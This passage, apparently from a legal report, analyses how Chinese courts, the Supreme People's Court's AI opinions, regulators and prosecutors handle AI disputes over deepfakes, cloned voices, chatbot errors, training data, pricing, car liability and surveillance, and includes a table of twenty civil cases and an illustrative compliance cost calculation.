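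Article 4 of the opinions covers a person who generates a recognisable digital figure of someone and uses or publishes it. The Civil Code is broader because it also prohibits making someone's likeness without consent, even if the likeness is never used or published. A victim who finds degrading generated pictures of themselves on a colleague's computer might fall outside Article 4 but could still sue under the Code, which the opinions cannot narrow.

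The rule on digital copies of the dead applies when an unauthorised copy harms the dead person's name, likeness, reputation or similar interests. The article does not specify who can authorise a copy, and it gives no order of priority among relatives if, for example, a widow commissions a talking avatar of her husband and his parents object. The parents could at least argue that the avatar offends public morals, which Article 4 separately forbids.

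Article 8 is meant to let courts act quickly. It applies the Civil Code's existing injunction against violations of personality rights to cases involving AI. China Youth Daily (2026) reports that if delay would cause harm that is hard to repair, the court can order the user to stop and order platforms and AI providers to take the necessary measures. Si Yanli, deputy head of the Research Office, gave the example of someone whose face appears in a fabricated sexual story. An injunction suits that case because the victim is obvious. It would be less useful to Feng, the advertising actress who suspected that a drama's heroine had her face, because she would first need evidence that the face was hers.

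### Notice to the provider

Under Article 7, a person whose reputation or privacy suffers from a model's output can notify the provider, giving preliminary evidence and their real identity. The provider is liable for the resulting harm if it does not promptly stop the output. A user who maliciously prompts a model to produce infringing material is liable for the damage. The provider is expected to respond to a notice about such material with measures that include blocking the prompts, and can also be liable if it ignores the notice.

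According to *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026), Si reasoned that providers cannot easily review each result or foresee what users will type, but can act once someone complains. The drafters borrowed the safe harbour for hosts because they considered infringement by generative AI highly similar to ordinary online infringement.

The comparison is weakest when the model generates the false statement. Baidu's search engine, for example, described the lawyer Li Xiaoliang as a convicted criminal, though no user had uploaded that claim. Stopping such a claim also differs from deleting a video, because a model can generate the same falsehood again in other words. Courts will have to decide whether a filter that misses a rephrased question is good enough.

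However, a provider may be liable even if nobody has complained. The adjudication committee would not rule out such liability under Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which covers infringements that a provider knew or should have known about. People's Court Daily calls this the "red flag" principle and notes that the opinions contain no separate article on it. The platform that displayed Ultraman on its home page would probably still lose. It is harder to predict how a court would treat a false answer that no employee had seen.

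### Training on public personal data

Article 6 lets developers train models on personal information that people have published themselves or that others have lawfully made public. The use must stay within a reasonable scope, and the person must not have clearly refused. If the use would have a major effect on the person's interests, the developer needs consent.

The PIPL already used the phrase "reasonable scope", but judges found it hard to apply. Under Article 6 of the opinions, they should consider whether the model's function requires the data, how sensitive the data is, and what uses the person could have expected when publishing it.

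In practice this is an opt-out. A blogger who marks her videos as closed to paid software, as Liao did, has a good argument that she refused. Most people have never posted such a notice, and the article does not specify where to send a refusal or what a developer must do if one arrives after training. Article 4 also applies, so a developer might be allowed to train on a podcaster's public recordings but still infringe her rights if the model produces a voice that people recognise as hers.

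### Prices, false endorsements and cars

Under the pricing rule, as under the PIPL's existing ban, customers do not have to meet the antitrust requirements at issue in the ride-hailing suit, but they still have to prove the unequal treatment.

The SPC also supports punitive damages for consumers when a seller's use of AI to impersonate a celebrity amounts to fraud. When a bookseller's promoter cloned a parenting expert's voice, the expert sued and won. Under this rule, parents who bought the books because they believed the endorsement could also claim punitive damages if they could prove fraud.

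The opinions cover car accidents, although none of the leading judgments concerned cars. According to Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination*, when a vehicle defect and a driver's error together cause an accident, the victim can pursue the driver and the manufacturer or seller at the same time. CCTV (2026) reports that the opinions rely mainly on Article 1172 of the Civil Code for this. That article divides damages according to each party's responsibility, or equally if the court cannot determine the shares. If a court attributed a fifth of a 1 million yuan loss to faulty braking software, the manufacturer would owe 200,000 yuan under that article, and the victim could not make it pay the rest if the driver had no money.

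Manufacturers and sellers can also owe consumers compensation for misleading claims about how automated a car is. Drivers can face prosecution if they fit a device to evade the car's monitoring system and then cause a serious accident.

A self-driving car counts as a product, so its maker can be liable without fault. Sun explains that judges should assess a defect by considering the product's purpose, its capacity to learn and how much control the user had. He writes that generative AI mainly produces digital information and does not directly injure people. This is close to the Hangzhou court's reason for treating a chatbot as a service.

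### Can a claimant prove fault inside a closed system?

SPC officials defend fault liability by arguing that excessive liability would reduce a young industry's incentive to innovate (People's Daily, 2026). This argument fits the SPC's earlier message to the legislature about leaving a "margin for error", which Dang (2026) described in *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*.

The argument is strongest for a small developer that cannot test every possible answer or afford a large damages award, but the same standard covers the biggest companies. Xinhua puts the AI industry's size at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40% in a year, with over 6,600 companies by June 2026. People's Court Daily also cites the industry's size in its account of the drafting but does not estimate what stricter liability would cost. Members of the adjudication committee were themselves wary of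 protecting companies too much, and said companies could not take the profits without the responsibility.

The SPC had limited room to choose the standard of liability, because only a statute can impose strict liability. It had more freedom over how a claimant could prove fault. The rule is most open to objection on this point, because the developer holds the training data, safety tests and logs, while a user sees only an answer on a screen. The SPC's own newspaper, explaining why the court needed the injunction rule, lists difficulty of proof among the obstacles for people whose faces and voices others have copied.

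For copyright cases the opinions go some way to meet the objection:

1. The rights holder produces initial evidence that the defendant's AI generated the material and that it is substantially similar to the protected work.
2. A developer that denies infringement must then give evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model operates.
3. If necessary, it must support this with scientific theory.

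Li Jian's reason was that outsiders cannot obtain this evidence. The rule would help SCLA, which could show a court pictures of Ultraman. It may not help the four illustrators suing over Trik AI, because its first step requires a similar output and their complaint is about the training itself.

Li Jian explained that the rule covers only copyright. But three weeks after the release, the Shanghai appeal court that ruled for Wang, the little-known speaker, put a similar burden on a company over a cloned voice. The opinions may have influenced the judges, but that is hard to trace because a court has to base its judgment on the Civil Code either way.

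Other claimants can partly avoid the problem. Once a victim of defamation has notified the provider, they mainly have to prove when it received the complaint and what the model generated afterwards, and screenshots may be enough. When a company misuses personal data, the PIPL presumes fault.

The evidence rules still do not answer the objection for people whom a model harms once, before any notice, and without misusing their data. Suppose a patient follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a dose. Under Article 3, the judge should consider the setting, the system's autonomy and transparency, its risks, and which precautions were taken and technically possible. But the patient still has to show that the developer was careless. Article 17 requires courts to guide the parties on evidence and use appraisers and technical investigators, but these experts can interpret a developer's safety tests only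 if they have them. A judge could treat secrecy as a sign of fault because transparency is one of the factors, though Article 3 does not specify how it should count.

The opinions also cover the use of AI in litigation. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that parties who use AI to prepare filings must disclose this and check every law and case they cite. Those who fabricate evidence with AI risk fines, detention or prosecution.

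### The questions left open

The SPC did not decide whether AI-generated material can be copyrighted, or how the law should treat training AI on copyrighted works without permission. Li Jian said opinion had been sharply divided during the drafting and that the courts needed more experience. The SPC plans to guide judges through reference cases and its answer service for now, and to make a formal rule when conditions are right. Higher courts can also take over cases that might establish a rule, according to People's Court Daily's overview.

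The ruling that Li Yunkai held copyright in his AI-generated portrait therefore remains one court's view, as do the later rulings that refused copyright in other cases. The SPC did settle a similar question for patents, deciding that a person who uses AI can be the inventor if they made a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features. A similar rule for pictures would be close to the test in Li v. Liu, but the drafters could not agree on one. They may have to return to the question soon, because the national five-year plan calls for rules on who owns AI-generated material.

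The opinions give more guidance on liability for infringing output. A company cannot avoid liability merely because AI generated the picture. Judges should consider the type of service, who supplied the training data, what each party did, what precautions they took and who profited. These factors resemble the Hangzhou court's reasoning in the Ultraman case, but they do not settle whether a service infringes directly by generating the character on request, as the Guangzhou court held. Developers who release free open-source components may avoid liability if they disclose the components' functions and safety risks.

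Because the opinions do not address training, the evidence rule could be awkward for developers. A developer that keeps honest records may have to show a court that it copied thousands of unlicensed works, without knowing whether the judge will consider the copying fair use.

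## What the judgments have in common and where they differ

The SPC's opinions leave a lot to the judge in each case, so the earlier judgments are still the best evidence of what a claimant can win. The table compares twenty civil cases, including two new disputes between companies, one over a comic filter and the other over copied videos. The full text of many judgments is not public, so "No" in the fourth column means only that published accounts mention no CAC rule.

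| Case | Claimant v. defendant | Legal basis | CAC rule used? | Result | Money (yuan) | Other orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo gate | Guo v. safari park | Contract | No | Won in part | 1,038 | Delete face and fingerprint data |
| Tianjin gate | Gu v. property manager | Civil Code, SPC interpretation | No | Won on appeal | 6,200 (legal fees) | Delete face data; another way in |
| Cloned voice | Yin v. five companies | Voice rights | No | Won | 250,000 | Two apologies |
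| Dubbing app | Shi v. app company | Voice rights | No | Lost | 0 | None |
| Voice prompts | Wang v. company | Voice rights | No | Won | 50,000 | Not reported |
| AI companion | Mr. He v. app company | Name, likeness, general personality right | No | Won | 203,000 | Apology |
| Face-swap templates | Liao v. app operator | Likeness, personal information | No | Won on personal information | 3,500 | Apology |
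| AI drama | Dilraba v. producer and broadcaster | Likeness | No | Won | Not published | Apologies |
| AI portrait | Li Yunkai v. blogger | Copyright | No | Won | 500 | Apology |
| False conviction | Li Xiaoliang v. Baidu | Reputation | No | Won | None reported | Written apology |
| False campus | Liang v. chatbot company | Fault liability | Yes, to classify the chatbot | Lost | 0 | None |
| AI detector | Tang v. platform | Contract | Platform cited its filing; court saw no relevance | Won | 0 | Restore post; delete violation |
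| Hotel price | Hu v. Ctrip | Consumer fraud | No | Won | 6,045 | Limit on data collection (first court) |
| Ride prices | Li v. ride-hailing platform | Anti-Monopoly Law | No | Lost | 0 | None |
| Ultraman, Guangzhou | SCLA v. website | Copyright | Yes, to find fault | Won | 10,000 | Block prompts for the character |
| Ultraman, Hangzhou | SCLA v. platform | Copyright | No | Won in part | 30,000 | Remove pictures and add-ons; prevent more |
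| Medusa | Rights holder v. user and platform | Copyright | No | Won against user only | 50,000 | Not reported |
| *Yanxi Palace* clips | iQIYI v. ByteDance | Copyright | No | Won | 2 million | Not reported |
| Comic filter | Douyin v. Yiruike | Unfair competition | No | Won | 1.6 million | None |
| Video scraping | Video company v. media company | Unfair competition | No | Won | 5 million | Undo the effects |

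### Old law and small sums

All twenty claims relied on laws that apply well beyond AI. The courts used a CAC rule in only two. In Guangzhou, the website's breaches of the rule helped SCLA prove fault. In the chatbot case, the rules helped the company, because the court took the word "service" from them and counted the company's filings and security assessments as evidence of care. In Tang's case, however, the platform's filing did not help it.

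Every defendant was a business or a private user. Disputes over the use of AI by police or government agencies would normally come before a court as administrative cases, if at all.

Eleven of the fourteen individuals won something, but this doesn't show how often such claims succeed, because courts choose which cases to publicise. The median of the eight known awards to individuals is about 6,100 yuan. Only Yin, Mr. He and Wang received more than 10,000 yuan, and each had a voice or public image that businesses would normally pay to use. Courts mostly compensate for economic loss, and an ordinary zoo visitor doesn't lose a licence fee when a business uses their face.

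Besides money, courts most often ordered an apology. Other orders usually fixed the claimant's own problem, such as Gu's access to his building or Tang's hidden post. Only two orders are known to have changed what a system did for other users, and a company, SCLA, won both.

### Where the courts disagree

The courts disagree about cloned voices partly on legal doctrine, because the Beijing court counts recognition by people in the speaker's field and the Chengdu court did not. Shi would probably have lost in Beijing too, since he could not prove that anyone had used his recordings, but the producers who hire him could have testified for him there.

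Differences in the facts explain more of the disagreement over AI pictures. The courts that refused copyright mostly faced claimants with poor records of how they had made the pictures. The Guangzhou Internet Court also refused it, finding that an AI illustration was not a work because there was too little evidence of how it had been made. The law firm Merits & Tree reported that ruling in June 2026.

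The outcomes of the Ultraman cases depend on both facts and doctrine. A service that draws a famous character on request could be a direct infringer in Guangzhou but liable in Hangzhou only if it should have known what its users were doing.

The courts have also not settled who must produce evidence held in a company's system. Tang and Wang won because the companies could not account for results they controlled. Shi had to prove the copying himself, and the Chengdu court did not make the company disclose its training data, though the company had produced a recording contract. No general rule sets how much a claimant must show before the burden shifts to the company, and the SPC's opinions expressly provide for this shift only in copyright cases.

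### How Douyin proved that a rival had copied its model

A company can get much further with its claim if it has its own model to compare with the defendant's. In June 2020 Douyin launched a filter that redrew users' faces as comic characters in real time. Seven weeks later Yiruike released a similar filter on its app B612. Douyin sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition, asking for more than 5 million yuan.

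The Chaoyang District court in Beijing awarded 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in expenses. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment on 31 March 2025, protecting the model under the general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law but not the Copyright Law. The Beijing municipal collection of technology cases describes it as the first effective judgment in China to protect an AI model's structure and parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

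Douyin first had to show that it had something worth protecting. It documented the work of choosing a style, training the model on data and repeatedly tuning it, and the court found that the filter had brought in users and revenue. The finding of copying then rested on four points:

1. Yiruike had the opportunity to copy Douyin's filter.
2. The two filters produced very similar pictures, down to the same flaws.
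3. Technical experts compared the models themselves and found a high degree of identity in their structure, the data in their convolutional layers (which pick out patterns in an image), their resolution and their activation functions (the formulas that shape each layer's output).
4. Yiruike said an outside developer had built its model independently. The judge told it that it had to prove this, and it produced no adequate evidence of the development process, training or tuning.

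Some of these points are stronger than others. Two companies can easily aim for the same comic style, and many image models use the same activation functions. Shared flaws and matching layer data are much harder to explain by coincidence, because separate training runs normally produce different numbers. The fourth point would be weak alone, since a small company may keep poor records, but the similarities already called for an explanation from Yiruike.

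Shi had no such comparison. His evidence was his own voice and a score from an online tool, and nobody examined how the defendant had made its voice package. The Chaoyang judge read technical papers and called a seminar with AI specialists, which a court is less likely to do for a claim of 70,000 yuan.

A similar filter can still be lawful under the ruling. In the commentary on the case, the court system accepts similarity that comes from published research, lawful improvements or substantially different functions.

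### Five million yuan for copied videos

The scraping case involved simpler copying. A media company took short videos and their comments from a competitor's app, partly by technical means and partly by hand, and showed them on another app. The claimant counted more than 50,000 videos. The defendant denied running the second app and said that users had uploaded the videos, which were short and cheap to make.

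The court found unfair competition because the defendant had taken the results of the claimant's investment without making a similar one. It set damages at 5 million yuan after considering the defendant's bad faith, how long the copying had lasted, the app's downloads and the money spent advertising it. The defendant had records of views and income but refused to produce them, and the court counted that against it. The award stood after an appeal, and the SPC later designated the decision a guiding case.

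The video company's award of five million yuan was twenty times Yin's, but it came to no more than about 100 yuan a video. Chen, the photographer whose costume videos a Shanghai company altered, received about 577 yuan for each of his. The video company won more in total because it could bring 50,000 small losses to court as one claim. It also kept the money, since the court was protecting its interest in the collection, which is separate from any copyright the videos' makers might have.

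Awards to companies varied widely. One firm had recorded 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech for training AI and released 200 of them under an open-source licence. A competitor then offered those 200 hours for download and broke the licence. The firm received 102,300 yuan, less than half of Yin's award. In another case, a court awarded two related companies about 12 million yuan over a traffic congestion index that another business had scraped and sold. The appeal judges upheld the sum but ruled that the scraping became improper only after the companies had put up technical barriers against it.

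Companies did not win a larger share of what they claimed than individuals did. Yin received 42% of her claim and Douyin about a third, while SCLA received 10% in Hangzhou and iQIYI about 7%. These percentages are only a rough guide, since claimants can choose a high figure for tactical reasons.

The difference is harder to defend when the harm is to reputation. In a case in the SPC's 2026 work report, a Henan court ordered a livestreamer to pay 2.6 million yuan for persistently attacking a well-known company and its head. Li Xiaoliang, the lawyer whom Baidu's AI described as a convicted criminal, got a letter of apology. The livestreamer had acted deliberately and Baidu had not, which justifies a large difference, but a lawyer can lose clients over a false report of a conviction even if nobody intended it.

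### Would a company save money by complying?

One can get a rough answer by comparing the company's expected damages with what it gains from the practice. Expected damages are the number of people affected, multiplied by the chance that any one of them sues, the chance that the person wins, and the cost to the company of each case it loses.

Suppose a company scans faces at its gates for a year without valid consent. Only one of these inputs comes from a real case.

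| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 100,000 | Invented |
| Chance that a person sues | 1 in 10,000 | Invented |
| Chance that the person wins | 60% | Invented |
| Cost of losing one case | 6,275 yuan | Legal and court fees in Gu's case |
| Gain from the gates | 120,000 yuan | Invented; the wages of two gate staff |

The expected cost is 100,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.6 × 6,275, or 37,650 yuan. That is less than a third of the gain, so the company would keep scanning. It would lose money only if about 32 or more of the 100,000 people sued.

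Even a rate of one in 10,000 may be too high. Chinese courts concluded 915 personal information cases in 2025, about one for every 1.5 million people. At that rate, the expected cost falls to about 250 yuan. The official category leaves out some relevant disputes, including contract claims like Guo's, and most people had no such claim to bring, but the true rate would have to be hundreds of times higher to reach the break-even point.

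The same calculation gives a very different result for the video scraper, which had one obvious opponent with lawyers and a large loss. If that company had an 80% chance of suing and a 70% chance of winning (both figures are invented), an award of 5 million yuan would mean an expected cost of 2.8 million yuan.

The calculation leaves out several costs, including the gate company's own legal fees, which it has to pay even when it wins. At a hypothetical 10,000 yuan a case, ten lawsuits would add 100,000 yuan, bringing the total to 137,650 yuan and making the scanning unprofitable. Legal fees can therefore put more pressure on a company than a judgment against it.

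Court orders also matter. Once a property manager has installed a card reader for one resident, it can offer cards to the others fairly cheaply. An order to withdraw a cloned voice would end all income from it, which could easily exceed the damages.

Publicity can drive away a company's customers and raise the chance of further suits. After one resident wins, the neighbours know which rule to cite and what evidence to keep. Liao and Wu each sued the same face-swapping app. Publicity may also attract a regulator, whose penalty does not depend on how many people sue. A Beijing regulator fined a company 200,000 yuan over an advert with an AI-generated likeness of a television host.

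These costs might be enough to make a small company change its system. A large company can spread its legal costs over millions of users, settle with the few who complain, and leave the system unchanged for everyone else.

### Room for error

Courts also consider how their rulings might affect the AI industry. In the *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report*, Zhu (2026) praises judges for leaving room for error in technological innovation, and says the courts aim both to encourage innovation and to define the limits of liability in AI cases. The passage is in the section on support for China's self-reliance in science and technology, which also covers stronger protection for intellectual property.

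The SPC's example protects developers less than the phrase suggests. A generative AI service made a mistake, but its developer had taken proper care and the claimant had suffered no actual harm. A claimant who can show neither fault nor harm would lose an ordinary negligence case. Developers would learn more from a case in which the claimant had been badly hurt or the precautions were doubtful.

Industrial policy seems to have had more effect on how strictly courts judge a company's conduct and on what they order it to do. The Hangzhou court cited the burden on providers when it rejected strict liability for chatbots. The Chengdu court said people should tolerate a reasonable similarity in synthetic voices. The Nanjing court ordered Baidu to make only a written apology, partly because the technology was at an early stage. According to the defendant's lawyers, the court in the Hangzhou Ultraman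 case praised the platform's business model for helping users create and rejected the unfair competition claim, but still held the platform liable for copyright infringement.

The same policy can help a claimant. Li Yunkai benefited from the Beijing court's wish to encourage people to create with new tools, and Douyin benefited from the courts' wish to reward investment in models. But the policy does not let companies pass on every cost. Zhang reports that a Hangzhou fintech firm told a worker AI could replace him, then dismissed him when he refused a demotion and pay cut. The court held that businesses cannot make employees bear the costs and risks of technological change.

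None of these courts is reported to have estimated what a ruling for the claimant would have cost the industry. Most awards to individuals would be less than an engineer's monthly salary, so fear of damages is a weak reason for restraint. Concern about orders is more reasonable, because a developer forced to remove every picture of Ultraman from its training data might have to train the model again, at a cost far greater than SCLA's loss. The Guangzhou and Hangzhou courts both refused to order deletion on that scale but still made the companies act against the infringing pictures.

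## Enforcement by regulators and prosecutors, and what courts do not hear

Regulators, police and prosecutors carry out most AI enforcement in China, and little of their work ends in a published judgment. Between April and early July 2026, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products, while there have been about twenty leading civil cases since 2019. Nearly all the enforcement figures come from the agencies themselves.

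### Checks before launch

A company usually has to go through the CAC before offering generative AI to the public. Under the 2023 generative AI rules, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. An app built on another firm's filed model needs a lighter registration. In late 2025 the CAC announced 73 more filings and 35 more registrations, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025).

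Beijing had more than 200 filed models by January 2026. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) puts this at 30% of the country's total, which implies about 670 nationwide.

These checks let the CAC keep a service off the market before it harms anyone, which a civil court cannot do. But the number of filings shows only how many companies applied and passed, and nobody has published an estimate of how many should have filed. A filing also guarantees little about what a model will generate, since the company behind the Hangzhou chatbot that invented a college campus had completed its assessments and filings.

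### Campaigns and their totals

The CAC also runs short campaigns in which local offices and platforms concentrate on a list of problems. The three-month campaign in 2025 dealt first with illegal AI applications and labelling, and then with impersonation, rumours and pornography, according to China Daily (2025). The 2026 campaign was to run for four months, and its targets included large models that were unregistered or lacked proper safety reviews, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

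The national totals below come from the CAC and other cyberspace authorities, and the Shanghai figures from the city's regulator.

| Action | Items removed | Accounts penalised | AI products or services |
|---|---|---|---|
| National campaign, first phase, 2025 | Over 960,000 | Nearly 3,700 | Over 3,500 |
| Shanghai, late April to June 2025 | Over 820,000 | Over 1,400 | About 2,700 AI agents |
| Unlabelled AI content, February 2026 | Over 543,000 | 13,421 | Not reported |
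| National campaign, first phase, 2026 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | Over 14,000 |
| National campaign, second phase, 2026 | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Over 2,400 websites and apps |

These numbers are easy to overinterpret. China Daily reported the "removal" of more than 14,000 products in the first phase of 2026, but the CAC's July 2026 statement uses a broader word, *chuzhi* ("dealt with"), which could cover anything from a warning to closure. The CAC's statement on the second phase lists warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure as penalties for services that refused to correct their problems.

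The first-phase totals for 2026 were about four times those for 2025 for products, six times for items and seven times for accounts. The number of people using generative AI in China grew much less, by 142% to 602 million in the year to December 2025. The rest of the increase could come from more violations per user, more thorough searching or a wider definition of what to count, but the totals alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

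Between the first and second phases of the 2026 campaign, the number of products caught fell from 14,000 to 2,400, while the number of penalised accounts nearly doubled. The first phase targeted unfiled models, weak filters, missing labels and tampering with training data, so it caught more products. The second targeted what people posted, such as fake disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities and violent cartoons aimed at children, so it caught more accounts. The fall in products is therefore not evidence that AI companies had started to comply.

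Shanghai's share of the national enforcement totals looks unusually high. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that the city's regulator worked through platforms such as Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD. If its figures are part of the national first-phase totals in MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*, Shanghai accounted for about 85% of the items and three-quarters of the products. Local offices supervise the platforms in their own area, so the figures may largely reflect where big platforms have their headquarters. The Shanghai and national regulators may also have counted differently.

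### Penalties against named companies

On 28 April 2026 the CAC named three ByteDance products that had failed to label AI content effectively. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) identifies them as the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad), the character-chat app Catbox and the media-generation platform Jimeng. The CAC said they had broken the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI rules and the labelling measures, according to *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (TechNode, 2026).

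Officials summoned the operators of three ByteDance products, ordered them to fix their labelling, and warned and penalised those responsible. Reuters notes that the CAC gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the penalty cost ByteDance more than it had saved by not labelling. The order may matter more than the penalty, because it applies to everything people make with the three products. By contrast, when Tang won a case against a platform over its AI detector, the court's order covered only one post.

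The CAC has also acted against people who post unlabelled content. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports penalties against 13,421 accounts in February 2026. The violations included invented stories and impersonation of public figures, so the total does not show how many people lost an account or a post only for omitting a label.

Market regulators can fine companies over AI content under ordinary consumer law. One Beijing case began on 6 February 2025 with a call to the city's public hotline about a company selling fish oil. The company claimed in its videos and livestream displays that the oil relieved headaches and numb hands, and it had used AI to make a well-known state television host appear to recommend it. According to the Beijing municipal collection of technology cases, the Haidian district regulator got written replies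 from the broadcaster and the host on whether they had agreed to the advert, rather than sending the video for forensic analysis, which is slow and expensive.

In June 2025 the regulator fined the company 200,000 yuan for making medical claims about an ordinary food and inventing an endorsement. Both acts breach the Advertising Law, whether or not AI is involved. The advert had been online for less than a month and the company had sold just over 900 units, so the fine came to about 220 yuan a unit. The regulator took into account that this was a first offence and that the company had removed the advert before the investigation formally opened. Even so, the fine was far larger than most awards individuals have won in court, and the host did not have to sue.

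Police also deal with some false content. In August 2026 they publicised 14 cases of online rumours about businesses, several involving AI. One man in Henan used AI to fake a car crash, and another in Jiangsu falsely claimed that a company's genuine driving video was AI-made. Most people involved received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026).

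### Criminal prosecutions

The national prosecutors' office said it had prosecuted 4,739 people in 2025 over data security breaches "in fields such as artificial intelligence and e-commerce", Dang reported. The figure is not a count of AI crimes, because it could include someone who sold online shoppers' addresses, and people who used AI to commit fraud would normally be counted in the fraud statistics instead.

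Deng, who was convicted in Beijing in May 2025, was the second kind of offender. In 2024 he used face-swapping software to look like a video blogger, used a false name and identity card, and met a woman surnamed Liu through a matchmaking service. After gaining her trust, he told her he imported cars and wanted to make her his finance director. He persuaded her to buy cryptocurrency and transfer it into a fake car-trading app. He disappeared when her balance reached 2 million yuan.

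Deng would not confess, and nobody had a record of him using the software during the deception. Prosecutors found the fake documents and test screenshots from the software on his devices and in his online storage. He had disguised his face but apparently not his voice, which a forensic comparison then matched to voice messages Liu had kept.

The Daxing District court sentenced Deng to eleven and a half years in prison and fined him 150,000 yuan. A man who had withdrawn and moved about 1.31 million yuan for him got three years, and the man whose company built the app got one year. Nobody appealed. In the official commentary, the prosecutors explain that face-swapping is not a crime in itself and that Deng had used it as a tool for fraud. The case is therefore good evidence that using AI does not protect a fraudster from ordinary criminal law, but it is of little use for judging whether companies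 follow the AI rules.

### When prosecutors sue for the public

Article 70 of the PIPL also lets prosecutors bring public interest litigation against a company that mishandles the personal data of many people. If a government agency fails to enforce the law, prosecutors first send it a formal suggestion, then sue if it does not respond properly. Supreme People's Court Monitor describes this procedure in a set of model cases, one of which concerned a county employment bureau that had let employers advertise men-only jobs on a platform it sponsored. Prosecutors could use the same procedure against a local regulator that ignored unlawful face scanning.

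In the best facial recognition example, prosecutors in Shanghai's Jiading district investigated two race-photograph apps, and the platforms then deleted more than 600,000 photographs. Guo Bing's lawsuit resulted in the deletion of only his own data. Published accounts of the Jiading case mention no judgment, so anyone who looked only at court rulings would miss it.

Prosecutors can also attach a public interest claim to a criminal case, as they did against Li Kaixiang, whose app stole photographs from users' phones. The court gave Li a suspended prison sentence and ordered him to apologise in the national media and delete the app and the stolen data.

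Ordinary people cannot make prosecutors bring such a case, as Guo found before he sued. Prosecutors choose which complaints to pursue.

### Has anyone measured compliance?

No one seems to have published an independent audit of how many Chinese services label AI content or obtain valid consent for facial data. The closest thing is a 2025 government test, in which the National Cybersecurity Information Center checked apps in one app store between 16 April and 15 May and named 35 that had collected personal data illegally. OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) calls them all AI chat apps in its title, but its summary describes 35 mobile apps, including those two chatbots.

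The published summary omits the number of apps tested, so the failure rate is unknown. It would be 70% if the centre tested 50 apps, but under 1% if it tested 5,000. The summary also omits how the centre chose the apps, and officials looking for violations may well start with those that have attracted complaints.

An audit of labelling would not be hard to design. Researchers could generate 400 pictures with a representative set of services and check each file for a visible label and a hidden one in its metadata. If 80% had both, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, provided the sample was random. Researchers could then post copies without the labels to see how often platforms detected them as AI-generated. This second test would need permission from the platforms or the CAC, because users must declare AI content and may not remove its labels.

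Consent is harder to measure, because a company can have a consent form and still refuse entry to anyone who does not sign it. Researchers would have to visit a random sample of hotels, gyms and housing compounds and ask to enter without a face scan, as a Sixth Tone reporter did at Guo's zoo.

### Strict, selective or cyclical

Scholars have described Chinese technology enforcement as strict, as selective and as cyclical. The AI record offers some support for each description.

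The argument that enforcement is strict rests on the checks before launch, the millions of deleted posts and the action against ByteDance, one of the country's largest technology companies. App stores now also enforce some of the rules. Huawei's store, for example, checks AI apps for filings and labels before listing them. Developers in China therefore face more controls before release than the small court awards suggest. But strictness also depends on how likely offenders are to be caught, and without an audit nobody knows how many unlabelled videos stay online.

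The evidence that enforcement is selective is stronger. The CAC's examples from the second phase of 2026 cover distorted versions of literary classics, false news, impersonation, violent content, harm to children, automated accounts and sexual chatbots. None concerns unfair pricing or forced face scans. The CAC also replaced most of the characters in the offenders' names with asterisks, so outsiders cannot check what happened to them. Regional offices also chose different methods. Beijing's told platforms to improve their detection of new variants, while Shanghai's had them inspect themselves, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

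Selective enforcement can be fair, since any regulator with limited staff has to set priorities, and market regulators have their own powers over pricing. The Jiading apps are more troubling because the consent rule they broke had been in force for years when prosecutors stepped in.

The 2025 and 2026 campaigns are consistent with the cyclical account. Both started in April, ran in two phases and targeted unregistered services and missing labels. If the 2025 campaign had solved those problems, the CAC would have had less reason to return to them a year later. However, the labelling measures took effect between the two campaigns and created new duties to enforce. The CAC also acted against unlabelled content in February 2026, outside either campaign. Two campaigns are too few to establish a cycle. Finding out whether companies comply less after a campaign ends would require measuring compliance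 before, during and after it.

### Police surveillance

The state is one of the largest users of facial recognition in China, but there appears to be no published judgment on whether a police surveillance system is lawful. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025), a guide to AI in criminal justice, describes two national camera projects. Skynet tracks suspects by their faces, mainly in cities, while Sharp Eyes links street cameras and some household cameras in smaller towns and the countryside. In Xinjiang, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform has flagged people as suspicious for using a VPN, having too many children or keeping an unusual amount of fuel in a vehicle. Police have used these alerts as grounds for detention.

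A person who wanted to challenge such a system would face several legal obstacles:

- **Consent.** The PIPL applies to state bodies, but Article 13 lets them process data without consent when they need it for their legal duties. Under Article 35, they do not have to notify the person if that would get in the way of those duties.
- **Public cameras.** Article 26 allows recognition equipment in public places where public security requires it, with conspicuous signs.
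- **Remedy.** If a state body breaks the PIPL's rules, Article 68 leaves it to higher authorities to order a correction and discipline the officials.
- **Standing.** Under the Administrative Litigation Law, a claimant must have a legal interest in a particular administrative act. Someone whom a street camera scans along with thousands of others has no decision to point to, and may never learn of the scan.
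- **Criminal investigations.** Administrative courts do not review steps that police take under the Criminal Procedure Law.

The SPC's 2021 interpretation on facial recognition does not help either, because it does not cover the police. It is less clear what would happen if someone sued a private contractor. In Xi'an, a subsidiary of the camera maker Hikvision built and runs the Sharp Eyes platform, according to the Blavatnik guide. The subsidiary is a private party but would probably argue that it was doing the police's work.

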